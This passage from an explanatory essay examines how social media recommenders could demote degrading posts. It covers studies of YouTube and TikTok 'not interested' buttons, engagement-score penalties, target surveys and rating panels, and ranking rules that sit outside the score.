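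Agan and colleagues propose using surveys to correct an engagement score instead of replacing it. A platform would find the kinds of posts that people engage with more than they say they want to, predict the size of that gap for every new post and adjust the ranking accordingly. The method needs only a small survey and no list of groups. But it corrects only for posts that viewers regret, so it would not lower the ranking of a mocking post that they enjoy without regret.

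### Whether "not interested" works

Many platforms already let users reject a post. In September 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy nonprofit, published *Does This Button Work?*, a test of these controls on YouTube that used data from 22,722 volunteers. The report described the controls' effect as "meager". "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations and the dislike button 12%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. The most effective control cut unwanted videos by almost half, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*.

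Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found a much larger effect with test accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, then repeatedly tried to remove that topic from its recommendations. Pressing "not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted videos from the homepage on average. For channels of the alt-right, a white nationalist movement that is often openly antisemitic, the unwanted share of homepage recommendations fell from 18% to zero. The 18% was only nine recommendations out of 50, so the estimate for this topic is imprecise. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a video.

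The two studies can both be right. Liu and colleagues point out that Mozilla's volunteers could press a button and then keep watching similar videos. The test accounts consistently rejected one topic and did nothing else. Mozilla therefore measured how well the buttons work for people with ordinary habits, while the test accounts show how well they can work for someone very persistent.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's phone app by copying one account's viewing history onto several others, then having these identical accounts respond differently to cooking videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 recommendations for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "not interested". The last figure is close to what a new account would get.

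The effect did not always last. The team ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 tests when the account had only skipped the videos, and in five when it had used the button. Someone trying to avoid degrading clips could therefore undo some of the effect by watching a few out of curiosity. However, none of the three topics involves contempt, and Mosnar and colleagues warn that TikTok may ignore some deliberate actions by test accounts.

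Few people use these buttons anyway. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 44% of US adults who used YouTube did not know that the "not interested" button existed. TikTok puts its version in the share menu or behind a long press. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Defaults matter much more. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. Even a button that worked perfectly would mainly change the feed of the person who pressed it.

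### Bringing targets into the objective

To protect people who are not looking, a platform has to include something other than the viewer's wishes. The simplest way is a penalty:

Score = viewer's score − penalty × probability that the post degrades a group

The ranker scores the post again for each viewer, so the platform applies the penalty every time it considers showing the post. The total penalty grows with the audience, much as a pollution tax grows with emissions. But the platform cannot determine from viewer surveys how large the penalty should be.

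In the earlier worked example, the mocking post had 0.190 points and the neighbour's photo 0.058. If a classifier gives the mocking post an 80% chance of being degrading, a penalty of 0.175 scaled by that probability takes off 0.14 points and puts the post just below the photo. But if another viewer loves such posts and this one starts with 0.6 points in their feed, it still has 0.46 after the penalty and stays on top. A fixed penalty therefore works least well for the viewers who most enjoy such posts. Milli and colleagues' tie-break has the same weakness, since it never removes a hostile post to make room for one the viewer wants less.

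Reports from targets would provide information that viewers can't. Cunningham and colleagues note that classifiers often miss what people experience as harassment, partly because harassment depends on context, such as who the harasser is. Meta has asked Facebook and Instagram users in surveys whether they had experienced bullying in the past week, and such surveys can detect the effects of product changes. In 2020, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying users reported less severe, though no less common. These surveys miss attacks that the targets don't know about.

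Organised groups can abuse reports, which is why X limits their influence and some platforms have explored trust scores for users. A panel would be harder to manipulate because its members could not choose which posts to rate. The platform could recruit people from groups that posts often degrade, show them a random sample of posts about their group and train a model on their answers. It would not need to record every user's religion or ethnicity. Panel members would sometimes disagree about a joke, so the platform would still have to decide how many objections are enough.

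The third option is a rule outside the score, such as never recommending a post to strangers if the panel's model rates it as clearly degrading. Predicted engagement could not override this rule, so it would apply even to viewers whose predicted engagement outweighs a penalty. However, a small rating error near the threshold can stop a harmless post from being recommended to any strangers, whereas a penalty would only lower its rank a little.

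A rule can also work without judging whether a post is contemptuous. In 2021, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. If X ignored predicted replies and quotes for posts about political and social issues, the score of the mocking post in the example would drop from 0.190 to −0.110, well below the photo's. Like Piccardi and colleagues' extension, the rule would miss mockery that doesn't look political. A migrant's account of abuse would also lose its points for replies and quotes, but it would no longer compete with mockery that earned more of them.
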